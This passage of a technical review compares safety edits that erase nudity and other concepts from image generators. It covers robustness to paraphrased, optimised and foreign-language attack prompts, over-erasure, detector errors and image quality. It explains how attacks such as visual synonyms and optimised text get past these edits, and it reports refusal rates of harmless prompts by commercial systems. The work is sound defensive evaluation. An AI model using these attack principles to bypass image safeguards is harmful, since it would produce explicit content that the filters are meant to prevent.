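Most of the results so far come from the people who invented the method being tested. They choose the prompts, the detector and the settings for rival methods, and another group can get very different results, as happened with Co-Erasing. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare SafeGen, which learns from censored pictures, with methods that define nudity in words. Each paper also proposes its own method, so the researchers had no reason to favour SafeGen but also little reason to tune it carefully.

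### Paraphrases and optimised text

A prompt can be unfamiliar to an edited model in two quite different ways. A paraphrase asks for the same picture in other ordinary words. Optimised text comes from an algorithm that alters a prompt, often into gibberish, until the model treats it like an explicit request. The standard test sets mix the two:

| Prompt set | Where the wording comes from | Type |
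|---|---|---|
| I2P | People wrote the prompts and shared them online | Ordinary language |
| META | An automated system that uses euphemism and implication | Paraphrase |
| Visual synonyms | A language model swaps explicit words for harmless ones | Paraphrase |
| SneakyPrompt | An automated search for replacement words, real or invented | In between |
| MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, Prompting4Debugging | Algorithms that optimise the text or its embedding | Optimised text |
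| NSFW-56k | Machine-written captions of pornographic pictures | Neither |

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies SneakyPrompt as an optimisation attack, while *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) groups it with paraphrases because the attack replaces individual words.

Qi and colleagues also measured how far apart paraphrased and optimised prompts are inside Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The encoder adds a marker at the end of each prompt, and that marker's vector contains information from all the words before it. They compared these vectors using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance from harmless prompts was 0.496 for paraphrases (META) and 0.993 for optimised text (MMA-Diffusion), and the distance between paraphrases and optimised text was 1.000. Optimised text is therefore about as far from paraphrases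 as it is from harmless prompts, so a defence that stops one type of attack may not stop the other.

Their comparison of existing defences shows this. The table gives attack success rates for sexual content, in per cent. For the two text filters, success means the filter let the prompt through. For the other methods, it means NudeNet found nudity in the resulting images, with three images per prompt.

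| Defence | META | I2P | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text filter | 96.9 | 91.0 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 70.2 |
| Microsoft's text filter | 83.0 | 82.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 35.3 |
| SLD (Medium) | 32.8 | 55.0 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| ESD | 21.4 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 51.1 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| SafeGen | 14.0 | 54.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 41.0 | 70.0 |

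The text filters missed most paraphrases but caught much more of the optimised text, probably because it looks strange or still contains suspicious fragments. By contrast, the rates for SLD and ESD, which define nudity in words but act inside the image generator, rose steeply on optimised text.

SafeGen shows neither pattern. It did well on one set of paraphrases and badly on I2P, and its results on optimised text ranged from 19% to 70%. This is roughly what we would expect if its success depended more on the kind of picture a prompt produces than on the wording. But if it ignored wording completely and covered every kind of picture, its rates would be low in every column, and they are not.

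### Harmless words for things that look alike

The largest of the four comparisons tests a kind of paraphrase that should suit visual definitions especially well. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, study prompts whose words are innocent but whose pictures are not. For example, a prompt might mention red paint in a scene where the result will look like blood. They call this a visual synonym attack. Such a prompt has two properties:

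- Its text embedding is closer to that of a harmless prompt than to that of an explicit one.
- Its picture is closer to the explicit prompt's picture.

The first property should make an edit fail if it relies on the prompt's wording, while the second should not affect an edit that relies on visual features.

Huang and colleagues tracked the network's internal activations as the image formed. In the early steps, the activations resembled those for a harmless prompt, but in the middle steps they moved towards those for an explicit one. A check on only the prompt or the first few steps could therefore miss the explicit content.

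The researchers tested 16 existing defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the official code and default settings. SafeGen was the only one trained on censored pictures. Two of the word-based methods were built to withstand new wordings.

**AdvUnlearn** retrains the text encoder as a contest between two searches. One search looks for changes to the prompt that bring the erased concept back. The other adjusts the encoder so that those changes no longer work. The first search then looks for new ones, and the contest continues. In symbols, training looks for

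min over encoder weights ( max over changes to the prompt ( how strongly the concept returns ) )

Ordinary word erasure minimises the same kind of quantity for a fixed prompt.

**Receler** keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trainable modules, called erasers, to the image network. It trains the erasers against prompts optimised to bring back the erased concept. Another loss term limits the change to the parts of the image where the concept appears, which should protect the rest.

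Both methods still define nudity in words, but unlike ESD, which relies on one keyword, they search for wordings that get past the edit.

The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected. The first number in each cell is the full count, which includes bare bellies, feet, armpits and male chests. The second includes only genitals, buttocks, anuses and female breasts.

| Method | Visual synonyms | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell |
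|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 252 / 116 | 313 / 148 | 1,876 / 1,041 | 348 / 181 |
| ESD | 139 / 62 | 198 / 97 | 1,225 / 589 | 183 / 82 |
| SAFREE | 78 / 26 | 68 / 19 | 885 / 295 | 236 / 115 |
| SafeGen | 44 / 25 | 95 / 52 | 55 / 47 | 51 / 34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 26 / 6 | 11 / 2 | 79 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Receler | 20 / 5 | 38 / 16 | 688 / 140 | 5 / 3 |

On visual synonyms, SafeGen left 44 detections, compared with 139 for ESD. Huang and colleagues used the version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention, so both methods changed image layers. The difference in results therefore probably comes at least partly from SafeGen's training on pictures instead of a single word, although the two methods did not edit exactly the same layers.

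But AdvUnlearn and Receler did even better, with 26 and 20 detections. The difference is larger for the more explicit parts, where SafeGen left 25, AdvUnlearn 6, and Receler 5. By that count, SafeGen was also no better than SAFREE, which uses only a list of keywords.

The same check reverses the ranking of SafeGen and AdvUnlearn on MMA-Diffusion. AdvUnlearn had more detections in total, 79 to SafeGen's 55, but 77 of them were armpits. For the more explicit parts, AdvUnlearn had 1 detection and SafeGen had 47. AdvUnlearn had fewer detections of these parts than SafeGen on all four sets, and Receler had fewer on three. SafeGen's clearest win over a robust word-based method is against Receler on MMA-Diffusion.

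AdvUnlearn trains against optimised prompts, so its results on Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are perhaps unsurprising. Its results on I2P and visual synonyms matter more for the coverage argument, because it removed most of the nudity even though it had not trained on the ordinary language in those sets. TEA generalised in much the same way.

Some caution is needed about the size of these gaps. The visual-synonym test has only 89 prompts for nudity, apparently with one image each. NudeNet flagged 24% of SafeGen's images, 20% of Receler's and 17% of AdvUnlearn's, which comes to about 21, 18 and 15 images. On that measure the three methods are close. (In an appendix, Huang and colleagues wrongly describe SafeGen as suppressing words in cross-attention. They used the official weights, though, so this should not affect its results.)

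AdvUnlearn is safer, but its images match everyday captions less closely. Its CLIP score on these captions was 28.80, compared with 30.85 for the unedited model and 30.74 for SafeGen. Li and colleagues, who developed Co-Erasing, also criticise AdvUnlearn for matching harmless prompts poorly. SafeGen may therefore still be a reasonable choice where image quality matters more than blocking the last few explicit images. However, the results contradict the stronger claim that a method that defines unsafe content in words must fail when the wording changes.

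### Can word-based methods learn the new wording?

Huang and colleagues also retrained some of the word-based methods on visual synonyms and tested them on new prompts of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of images that the detectors flagged before and after retraining.

| Method | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 79.8 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 0.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.0 → 0.0 | 23.0 → 6.7 |

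ESD evidently failed on these prompts because its training set lacked examples of the new wording, not because of a limit on what the method can erase. Once the training set included such examples, the method handled other examples well. This helps developers who discover a new kind of paraphrase, but they have to discover it first, and the test does not show whether the retrained models resist any other kind.

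On the nudity task, the extra training lowered ESD's CLIP score from 30.58 to 29.56 but improved AdvUnlearn's CLIP score from 28.80 to 29.59 and its FID from 77.4 to 70.2. The researchers' claim that the extra training clearly harms ordinary images therefore holds for ESD but not for AdvUnlearn on this task.

SafeGen covers only nudity, so the violence tests could not compare defences that act on wording with one that acts on visual features. The results still count against a simple version of the coverage argument. A classifier flagged the unedited model's images as violent for 65% of the visual-synonym prompts. SAFREE reduced this to 8%, and Safe-CLIP, a retrained text encoder, reduced it to 5%. Huang and colleagues argue that defences acting on the prompt are poorly suited to this attack, but these two did well, possibly because the rest of the prompt still describes a violent scene after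 the most explicit words are gone.

It is also less clear what counts as a failure here. If a prompt asks for red paint and the model draws it, the classifier may label it as blood, so some of the flagged pictures may be accurate drawings of something harmless.

The AEGIS method left only 5 detections on the visual synonyms for nudity. It compares the activity of selected attention heads, which are parallel units inside an attention layer, with their activity for a short prompt that names the concept. When the two are similar, it pushes the current activity away from the activity for that prompt. Its definition of the concept is therefore partly verbal and partly visual. The researchers chose the heads using 60 other visual synonyms, so the low count is not an independent result. On Ring-A-Bell, which was not used to choose the heads, AEGIS left 11 detections, more than AdvUnlearn or Receler.

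A smaller test on FLUX.1-dev shows how badly a published result can hold up. In Ahn and Jung's own test, DES cut the average attack success rate on FLUX.1 to 8.9%. Huang and colleagues found almost no effect:

| Prompt set | Unedited FLUX.1-dev, % | With DES, % |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 37.0 | 34.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Visual synonyms | 85.4 | 82.1 |

The rates suggest that the edited model ran on fewer prompts than the unedited one, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. Huang and colleagues may also have set DES up incorrectly. Even so, the strong results of text-encoder methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer models.

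### Why a list of keywords transfers unevenly

SAFREE did about as well as SafeGen on visual synonyms and better on I2P, but much worse on optimised text. In *Keep It CALM*, Park and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such uneven results. They studied how much unsafe meaning a region of text-embedding space derived from a list of terms can capture.

They define a region's coverage of an embedding as the share of the embedding's squared length that lies inside the region. For example, if an embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the region consists of the first axis, coverage is 0.6² = 0.36. They built a region from six categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm, and measured its coverage of the seventh:

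transfer ratio = coverage of the unseen category / coverage of the six known categories

A ratio near 1 would mean that unsafe content shares features, so that a region built from some of it also captures the rest. The ratios were far below 1, and adding more directions to the region did not bring them close to 1. The categories had about as little in common with each other as unrelated harmless topics did, and much less than groups of dog breeds did.

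A single category had an effective rank of about 22, meaning its terms spread over roughly 22 directions. All seven categories together had an effective rank of 187, so a developer who wants to block them all with one region must remove many directions. These tests used new categories rather than new ways to ask for nudity, so they are only indirect evidence about paraphrases. Still, they suggest that a keyword region will protect mainly against content close to the terms on its list.

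### How well SafeGen's 99.4% holds up

SafeGen's headline removal rate of 99.4% comes from NSFW-56k, which tests explicit content in plain language, without paraphrases or optimised text. The next table compares removal rates, in per cent, from SafeGen's developers and two later groups. The rates for Huang and colleagues are calculated from their counts of all exposed body parts.

| Prompt set | SafeGen's inventors | Qi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
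|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56k | 99.4 | – | – |
| SneakyPrompt | 97.8 and 97.6 | 85.6 | – |
| I2P, sexual | 91.6 | 58.6 | 69.6 |
| META | – | 79.0 | – |
| Visual synonyms | – | – | 82.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | – | 92.3 | 97.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | 76.8 | 85.3 |
| Prompting4Debugging | – | 73.3 | – |

Neither group repeated the NSFW-56k test, so their results don't directly contradict the 99.4% figure. But where the prompt sets overlap, SafeGen did much worse than in the original evaluation. Part of the gap may be because the main results in that evaluation seem to be for SafeGen combined with SLD.

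Across the test sets, neither paraphrases nor optimised text is consistently harder for SafeGen. In both later studies, it does best on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts are optimised, and worst on I2P, whose prompts people wrote. In the I2P examples that Zhang and colleagues show, the unedited model's pictures look like classical paintings. SafeGen may not recognise painted nudes if most of its 100 explicit training images were photographs.

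The two studies reached opposite results when comparing SafeGen with ESD on I2P. In Qi and colleagues' test, ESD removed 81.0% of exposed body parts and SafeGen 58.6%. In Huang and colleagues' test, ESD removed 36.7% and SafeGen 69.6%. Huang and colleagues used a sample of 300 prompts that were especially likely to produce inappropriate images, and their detector settings counted bellies, feet and armpits. Neither difference obviously explains the reversal, so it is safest to conclude that the I2P results do not show which method is better.

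*PromptSafe* reports a much more favourable result on prompts from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of images that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Content | Unedited model | SafeGen | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 72.6 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| Violent | 28.4 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Disturbing | 18.9 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Political | 32.8 | 32.3 | 17.4 |

The figures are consistent with about 200 images per category, so SafeGen left around five unsafe sexual images, and the best method in that comparison left four. Qi and colleagues found a much higher attack success rate of 54% on I2P, but they used NudeNet, which looks for individual body parts, while the classifier in *PromptSafe* classifies the whole picture. That classifier might well classify a pixelated or blurred picture as safe even if NudeNet detects a body part in it.

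In the other rows, SafeGen had no effect on political images, as expected of a method trained only on nudity, but it reduced violent and disturbing images by more than half. Perhaps some of those images also contained nudity, or perhaps the edit blurs distressing images of bodies in general.

*Disciplined Diffusion* should not count as a successful retest of SafeGen, because its SafeGen figures are probably not new measurements. Zhang and colleagues list removal rates of 98.2% and 98.0% on the two SneakyPrompt sets, 92.7% on I2P and 99.4% on NSFW-56k, almost exactly the original figures. The last equals the original headline result, and the CLIP scores on harmless captions match those in the SafeGen preprint to two decimal places for the unedited model, SafeGen, ESD and several other baselines. Independent runs with random starting noise would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

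In independent tests, SafeGen's removal rate was between 59% and 97%, depending on the prompts. Other groups' results, such as the 93% in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, fall within that range.

### What changes with the language

A prompt in another language is a paraphrase that may share no words with the English prompts used in training. Changing the language affects generation at three points.

First, the text encoder divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, but a word from a language that was rare in the text used to build the list breaks into several. A Chinese character may even break into meaningless fragments. A long translation may also exceed Stable Diffusion 1.4's limit of 77 tokens and lose its last words.

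Second, the encoder must have learned what the tokens mean in combination. CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, was trained mainly on English captions. It works to some extent for other European languages, which share many words and names with English, but much less well for languages in other scripts.

Third, the image generator receives the encoder's embeddings and no other information about the prompt. If the encoder gives a French sentence nearly the same embeddings as its English translation, the generator will produce nearly the same picture. Meaningless embeddings will produce an unrelated or broken picture.

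Word-based edits are therefore most likely to fail in languages that the encoder understands only partly.

Methods that retrain the encoder might be especially vulnerable to prompts in other languages. AdvUnlearn and TEA change how the encoder handles English prompts, and their training doesn't guarantee the same change for Spanish or Chinese. Both were among the methods that did best with English paraphrases, but that success may not carry over.

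Methods that define unsafe content visually should do better, but not all to the same degree. SafeGen's training uses no English words, while DUO always trains with the same English word and could depend on it.

There seems to be no published test of SafeGen, DUO, VisualErase or a similar method on non-English prompts. The closest evidence comes from SafeGen's own paper, where the method handled SneakyPrompt's invented words as well as real ones. Like foreign words, invented words are unfamiliar strings that the encoder still maps to a meaning. But an algorithm chose the invented words because they worked on the model, which is not how translations are chosen.

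### Unsafe prompts in Chinese

The closest direct evidence comes from models without any safety edit. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, which can generate images as well as text. The researchers translated 30 detailed unsafe prompts into Chinese, generated ten images from each, and used OpenAI's moderation service to judge the images. The table gives the average percentage labelled unsafe, where the paper states it.

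| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Janus Pro | 61.3 | 19.7 |
| Janus | – | 18.3 |
| VILA-U | – | 24.3 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored as perfectly safe in Chinese only because it could not follow the prompts, and its images were damaged or unrelated to the request. The multimodal models could process Chinese well enough to produce unsafe images, though Janus Pro did so only about a third as often as in English.

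A separate experiment in English shows that damaged images can easily pass for safe ones. Leng and colleagues took 50 unsafe prompts with complicated or colloquial wording and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, while Janus Pro produced none for either set. Since the harmless versions failed almost as often, the main problem was the wording rather than the unsafe content. The moderation service labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

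The same mistake could make an edited model look safer in another language than it is. As an approximation,

unsafe rate = share of prompts understood × unsafe rate among those prompts

Suppose a model can follow 90% of unsafe English prompts, and its safety edit fails to block 5% of those. The unsafe rate is 4.5%. In a second language, the model can follow only 10% of the prompts, but the edit fails to block 40% of those. The unsafe rate is then 4%, slightly lower than in English, although the edit fails eight times as often on prompts the model can follow.

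The problem would also get worse as models improve. If a new text encoder raised understanding of the second language to 90% and the edit stayed just as weak, the unsafe rate would rise from 4% to 36%. Multimodal language models already process Chinese better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 does, so this matters in practice to anyone who adapts an English-trained edit to a newer generator.

For a fair test, researchers would translate both unsafe and harmless prompts, have fluent speakers check the translations, and discard any unsafe prompt that doesn't make the unedited model produce the unsafe image. They could then compare a word-based edit with a visual one on the remaining unsafe prompts, and use the harmless ones to check that neither edit had damaged the model's ability to follow prompts in that language. Languages that the encoder handles with only partial success would be the most informative.

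## What is lost: precision and the quality of harmless images

A model that produced only grey noise would pass every safety test described so far, so a safety score means little without measuring how the edit affected harmless images. The edit may make images distorted or less varied in general, which FID is meant to detect. Images may also look fine but stop matching harmless prompts, which lowers the CLIP score. Finally, the edit may cause over-erasure, removing harmless images that resemble the erased concept, such as a swimmer, a marble Venus or a diagram of a breast examination. Neither FID nor CLIP score measures over-erasure well.

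These losses do not always occur together. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity test, MACE improved FID from 14.0 to 12.8 but lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 24.2. In the gun test in *Beyond Text Prompts*, UCE and Co-Erasing had almost the same FID (35.56 and 35.94), but a classifier still recognised cameras in 87% of the relevant images after UCE and 40% after Co-Erasing.

Stronger edits usually do more damage to image quality. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) compares two settings of one word-defined method. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 1,234 with the unedited model to 224 with the weaker setting and 180 with the stronger one. FID, for which higher is worse, was 27.33 with the weaker setting and 29.64 with the stronger one.

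When a prompt mentions an erased concept, the harmless parts of the image can be lost too. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake, where one method removed the fireworks along with Iron Man. The paper measures this loss by comparing images generated from the full prompt with a version of the prompt that leaves out the unwanted concept. All ten methods tested preserved the harmless content of such prompts less well than the content of entirely harmless prompts.

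### Why everyday captions miss the boundary

Most researchers compute FID and CLIP score on COCO's everyday captions. Suppose 30 of 30,000 captions describe swimmers, and an edit ruins all 30 pictures. If each picture's CLIP score falls by 10 points, the average falls by only 0.01.

FID is even less sensitive. One part of it is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets of images. Ruining 0.1% of the images moves the average by 0.1% of the distance between the ruined images and their originals, which becomes one millionth of the squared distance. The other part compares how widely the features vary, and it also changes little when 99.9% of the images stay the same.

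A better test is to prompt for the look-alikes directly. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five word-defined methods this way, for example by erasing "cat" and then prompting for tigers and cheetahs. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images from each and classified the images with CLIP. The table gives recognition rates in per cent.

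| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Styles similar to an erased artist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

Methods that don't train on pictures also over-erase. AdvUnlearn and Receler, which resisted new wordings of nudity well, each lost about 20 points on similar objects and more than 40 on similar styles. UCE kept most of the look-alikes, but it left the object it was meant to erase recognisable in 42% of images.

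An edit can also damage a harmless object without removing it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested prompts that give an attribute to the erased concept and mention something the model should preserve. For example, a model edited to erase dogs might draw a spotted chair when prompted for a spotted dog beside a chair. With every method tested, the attribute appeared on the preserved concept more than half the time.

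### TICoE: pictures without the look-alike problem?

*Beyond Text Prompts*, published at CVPR 2026, also introduces TICoE (text-image collaborative erasing), which is meant to keep the robustness that pictures add while avoiding Co-Erasing's damage to look-alikes. TICoE uses ESD's training rule but changes the text and picture inputs.

For the text, GPT-5 writes a set of prompts about the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and every training step uses a random mixture of them:

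mixed embedding = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + … + w_N × e_N

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, which makes the mixture a convex combination. If three prompts had the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give (0.7, 0.5). No mixture can fall outside the triangle between the three points. The idea is to train on everything between the prompts without straying into unrelated meanings. (The program then rescales the mixture and can add a little noise, so the limit is not strict in practice.)

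The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. A temperature τ controls how even the weights are. The main text says a high τ makes them more even, but the formula and the appendix imply the opposite.

At the default τ of 0.7, each prompt in a set of 30 has an average weight of 3.3%, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. Nearly every mixture therefore blends many prompts and lies near the middle of the set, so an unusual phrasing at the edge gets little direct training.

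The developers consider about 30 prompts enough because the mixtures' similarity to the concept's own embedding stops rising at that point. This is weak evidence that the prompts cover the concept, because averaging more prompts can raise that similarity just by cancelling out what is distinctive about each one.

For the pictures, the original model generates 200 images of the concept. The program turns each image into a latent, adds noise, and makes smaller copies at 75% and 50% of the original width and height. A latent with 64 × 64 positions then supplies 4,096 + 2,304 + 1,024 = 7,424 positions in total. A small transformer, a network built from attention layers, relates all of these to each other, so it can combine fine details with the overall outline. The program keeps the output for the 4,096 full-size positions and adds half of it to the latent:

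fused latent = latent + 0.5 × transformer output

The image network and the transformer train together on the fused latent and the mixed embedding, with ESD's reversed guidance as the target. The developers argue that using several scales helps to separate a gun from things that merely accompany or resemble it. However, the loss includes no pictures of cameras or phones, so nothing in it directly tells the network what to spare. (Co-Erasing's refinement step, by comparison, uses the word to select parts of the picture.)

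### How well TICoE preserves look-alikes

To test for over-erasure, the developers propose a measure called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation. It uses prompts for harmless things that resemble the erased concept in shape or setting, and the score appears to be the share of images in which a classifier recognises those things. The developers tested phones, cameras and umbrellas after erasing guns, and dolphins, whales and goldfish after erasing tench.

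The table averages the three look-alikes for each erased concept and gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate, all in per cent. Forget-Me-Not is a word-defined method that weakens the cross-attention given to a concept.

| Method | Gun: attack success | Gun: look-alikes preserved | Tench: attack success | Tench: look-alikes preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 95.6 | – | 98.6 |
| ESD | 20 | 80.1 | 64 | 82.0 |
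| UCE | 36 | 91.9 | 20 | 75.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 64 | 90.0 | 92 | 84.7 |
| SPM | 60 | 88.9 | 86 | 84.0 |
| Co-Erasing | 10 | 49.4 | 18 | 65.1 |
| TICoE | 2 | 94.8 | 14 | 96.6 |

TICoE preserved nearly as many look-alikes as the unedited model and had the lowest attack success rate for both concepts. Co-Erasing did by far the most damage. If these results hold up, training on pictures does not have to cause much over-erasure.

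The advantage is probably smaller elsewhere. The camera score was 92% with the chosen settings, but 75% with 100 pictures instead of 200, and 71% when the program added a quarter of the transformer's output instead of half. The developers seem to have chosen the settings partly for their camera scores, so 92% is probably close to a best case. The scores also appear to be based on only about 45 to 63 images per look-alike, and one of the sample prompts for cameras describes a fashion portrait with no camera in it.

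The attack result for guns is similarly fragile. The success rate was 12% with 20 prompts in the training set, 2% in the final version, and 20% with 40 prompts. The developers attribute the weaker results with larger sets to redundancy, but variation between training runs could also explain them. Removing the multi-scale features raised the attack success rate to 16%, but the ablation includes no preservation score for that version. The central claim, that these features protect look-alikes, therefore rests mainly on example pictures and the indirect evidence from the settings.

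In a second comparison, every method used TICoE's larger set of prompts. UCE's camera score fell from 87% to 40%, SPM's from 86% to 63%, and ESD's from 68% to 60%, while TICoE's stayed at 92%. A broad verbal definition can evidently cause as much over-erasure as pictures do, at least in methods not designed to use one.

TICoE's results for nudity are less impressive. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 42% of the time against TICoE, compared with 56% against Co-Erasing and 71% against ESD. TICoE's FID was 32.8, better than Co-Erasing's 36.6 but worse than ESD's 31.0. The developers did not compute a preservation score for nudity. They show a few successful pictures of yoga and showering, but we don't know how often such requests fail.

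### Harmless pictures of people

No one seems to have published a count of how many harmless pictures of swimmers, classical nudes or medical patients a safety edit destroys, but the available studies measure related things.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, come closest for erased models. (They are a different group from the one behind Bi-Erasing.) They compared 13 methods using this measure:

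genital ratio difference = % reduction in exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks − % reduction in exposed feet, armpits and bellies

A method that removed 90% of the first group and 70% of the second would score +20. A negative score means the edit suppressed the milder parts more. SalUn, which uses unsafe images to find the weights to change, had the worst score, −6.4. The researchers suggest that it learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

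The other scores are not evidence that training on unsafe pictures always has this effect. MACE also uses unsafe images and scored +3.5. The version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention uses only words and scored −0.3. The measure is also hard to interpret, because an edit scores 0 whether it removes every exposed part or none, and a developer may want a nude figure's belly covered along with the rest of the body.

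Tests on celebrities show that erasing some people can also damage pictures of others. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities with TEA, a face classifier's accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% to 82.6%, a modest loss for a word-defined method. DUO did much more damage to other faces when Patel and colleagues used it to erase a single actor. Farashah and colleagues also found that part of some rival methods' apparent success came from producing no face at all.

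The best figures on wrongly blocked requests come from commercial systems and their filters, not from erased models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, used a language model to write harmless prompts that sound risky, with 200 prompts in each of nine categories for the main test. They checked samples by hand and found that at least 92% in every category were truly harmless. For sexual content, the systems refused these shares of prompts:

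| System | Harmless prompts refused, % | Unsafe prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0 | 99.5 |
| DALL·E 3 (API) | 34.0 | 98.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its image checker | 7.5 | 16.5 |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model often refused. The systems are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, two of them offer a comparison relevant to visual definitions. According to Cheng and colleagues, FLUX1.1 Pro checked the finished image, while DALL·E 3 checked both the prompt and the image. Both blocked nearly all the unsafe prompts, but FLUX1.1 Pro refused almost twice as many harmless ones. Reading the prompt as well may help distinguish harmless pictures from unsafe ones, but the researchers also ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting, which could explain some of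 the difference.

### When the detector is wrong

A detector's mistakes can make an edit look better or worse than it is. If the detector catches a fixed share of explicit images and wrongly flags a fixed share of the others, then

reported rate = share caught × true rate + share wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an edit reduces the true rate of explicit images from 80% to 5%. Detector A catches 90% of explicit images and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Detector B catches 80% of explicit images and wrongly flags none of the others.

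| | True rate, % | Detector A, % | Detector B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Edited model | 5 | 23.5 | 4 |
| Reduction | 94 | 69 | 94 |

Detector A reports nearly five times the true rate of explicit images for the edited model, and about four in five of the images it flags are harmless. Detector B misses some explicit images from both models but correctly measures the proportional reduction. False alarms matter most when an edit works well, because harmless images then make up most of the output.

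The results from Xiang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They scored attacks on edited models with NudeNet alone and then with their stricter judge, which combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates were:

| Method | NudeNet alone, % | Stricter judge, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100.0 | 39.8 |
| MACE | 81.7 | 7.7 |
| ESD | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| VisualErase | 30.5 | 0.0 |
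| STEREO | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 0.7 |

For VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but the stricter judge found recognisable explicit anatomy in none. The false alarms included blurred patches, covered people, suits of armour and puppets. By NudeNet's count, VisualErase is less safe than STEREO and AdvUnlearn, but the stricter judge puts all three at or near zero.

Part of the difference comes from the stricter judge's definition of explicit content, which excludes male chests and underwear. Only 64 of the images used to set that judge's thresholds were non-explicit, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The judge also misses some explicit images, so a count of zero shows only that they were rare.

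Other detectors have similar problems. Three attacks on the edit that erased Taylor Swift produced eight images that a face classifier labelled as Swift, but Xiang and colleagues saw no resemblance in any of them. A classifier also often labelled fishing scenes or other fish as tench, so the team reported no success rate for tench.

### FID before and after

The table collects the FID scores that each method's developers reported. They are for nudity, except AlignGuard's, which covers seven categories of unsafe content.

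| Method | Concept defined by | Unedited | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | A word | 14.50 | 13.68 | −0.82 |
| DES | Pairs of prompts | 16.57 | 15.44 | −1.13 |
| TEA | Pairs of prompts | – | 13.96 | – |
| CASE | Cross-attention outputs | 13.20 | 14.32 | +1.12 |
| SafeGen | Censored pictures | 20.05 | 20.31 | +0.26 |
| DUO (stronger setting) | Image pairs | 13.52 | 13.59 | +0.07 |
| AlignGuard | Image pairs | 69.77 | 70.96 | +1.19 |
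| VisualErase | Image pairs | 14.0 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| Co-Erasing | A word and pictures | – | 18.77 | – |
| TICoE | Many prompts and pictures | – | 32.77 | – |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | A score from CLIP embeddings | 37.35 | 52.28 | +14.93 |

These figures are not comparable enough to rank the methods. ESD's FID after erasing nudity ranges from 13.6 to 40.7 across the studies discussed here. The tests use different captions and numbers of images, such as 3,000 for AlignGuard and 30,000 for VisualErase, and smaller samples tend to give higher scores.

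TEA's FID of 13.96 and VisualErase's 15.5 may not measure the same thing. Farashah and colleagues may have compared each edited model's images with the original model's images instead of photographs. They list no FID for the unedited model, and the 5.52 they give SPM is far below Stable Diffusion's usual score against photographs.

The "Change" column is somewhat more useful, but it does not solve the problem. A one-point change may mean something different from a starting score of 14 than from one of 70. The amount of content erased also matters. MACE scored 12.8 when Xiang and colleagues erased nudity, but 51.2 when Chen and colleagues erased nudity, violence and horror together. DUO's small change for nudity is likewise weak evidence about its effect when erasing violence, where its stronger setting raised FID to 18.28.

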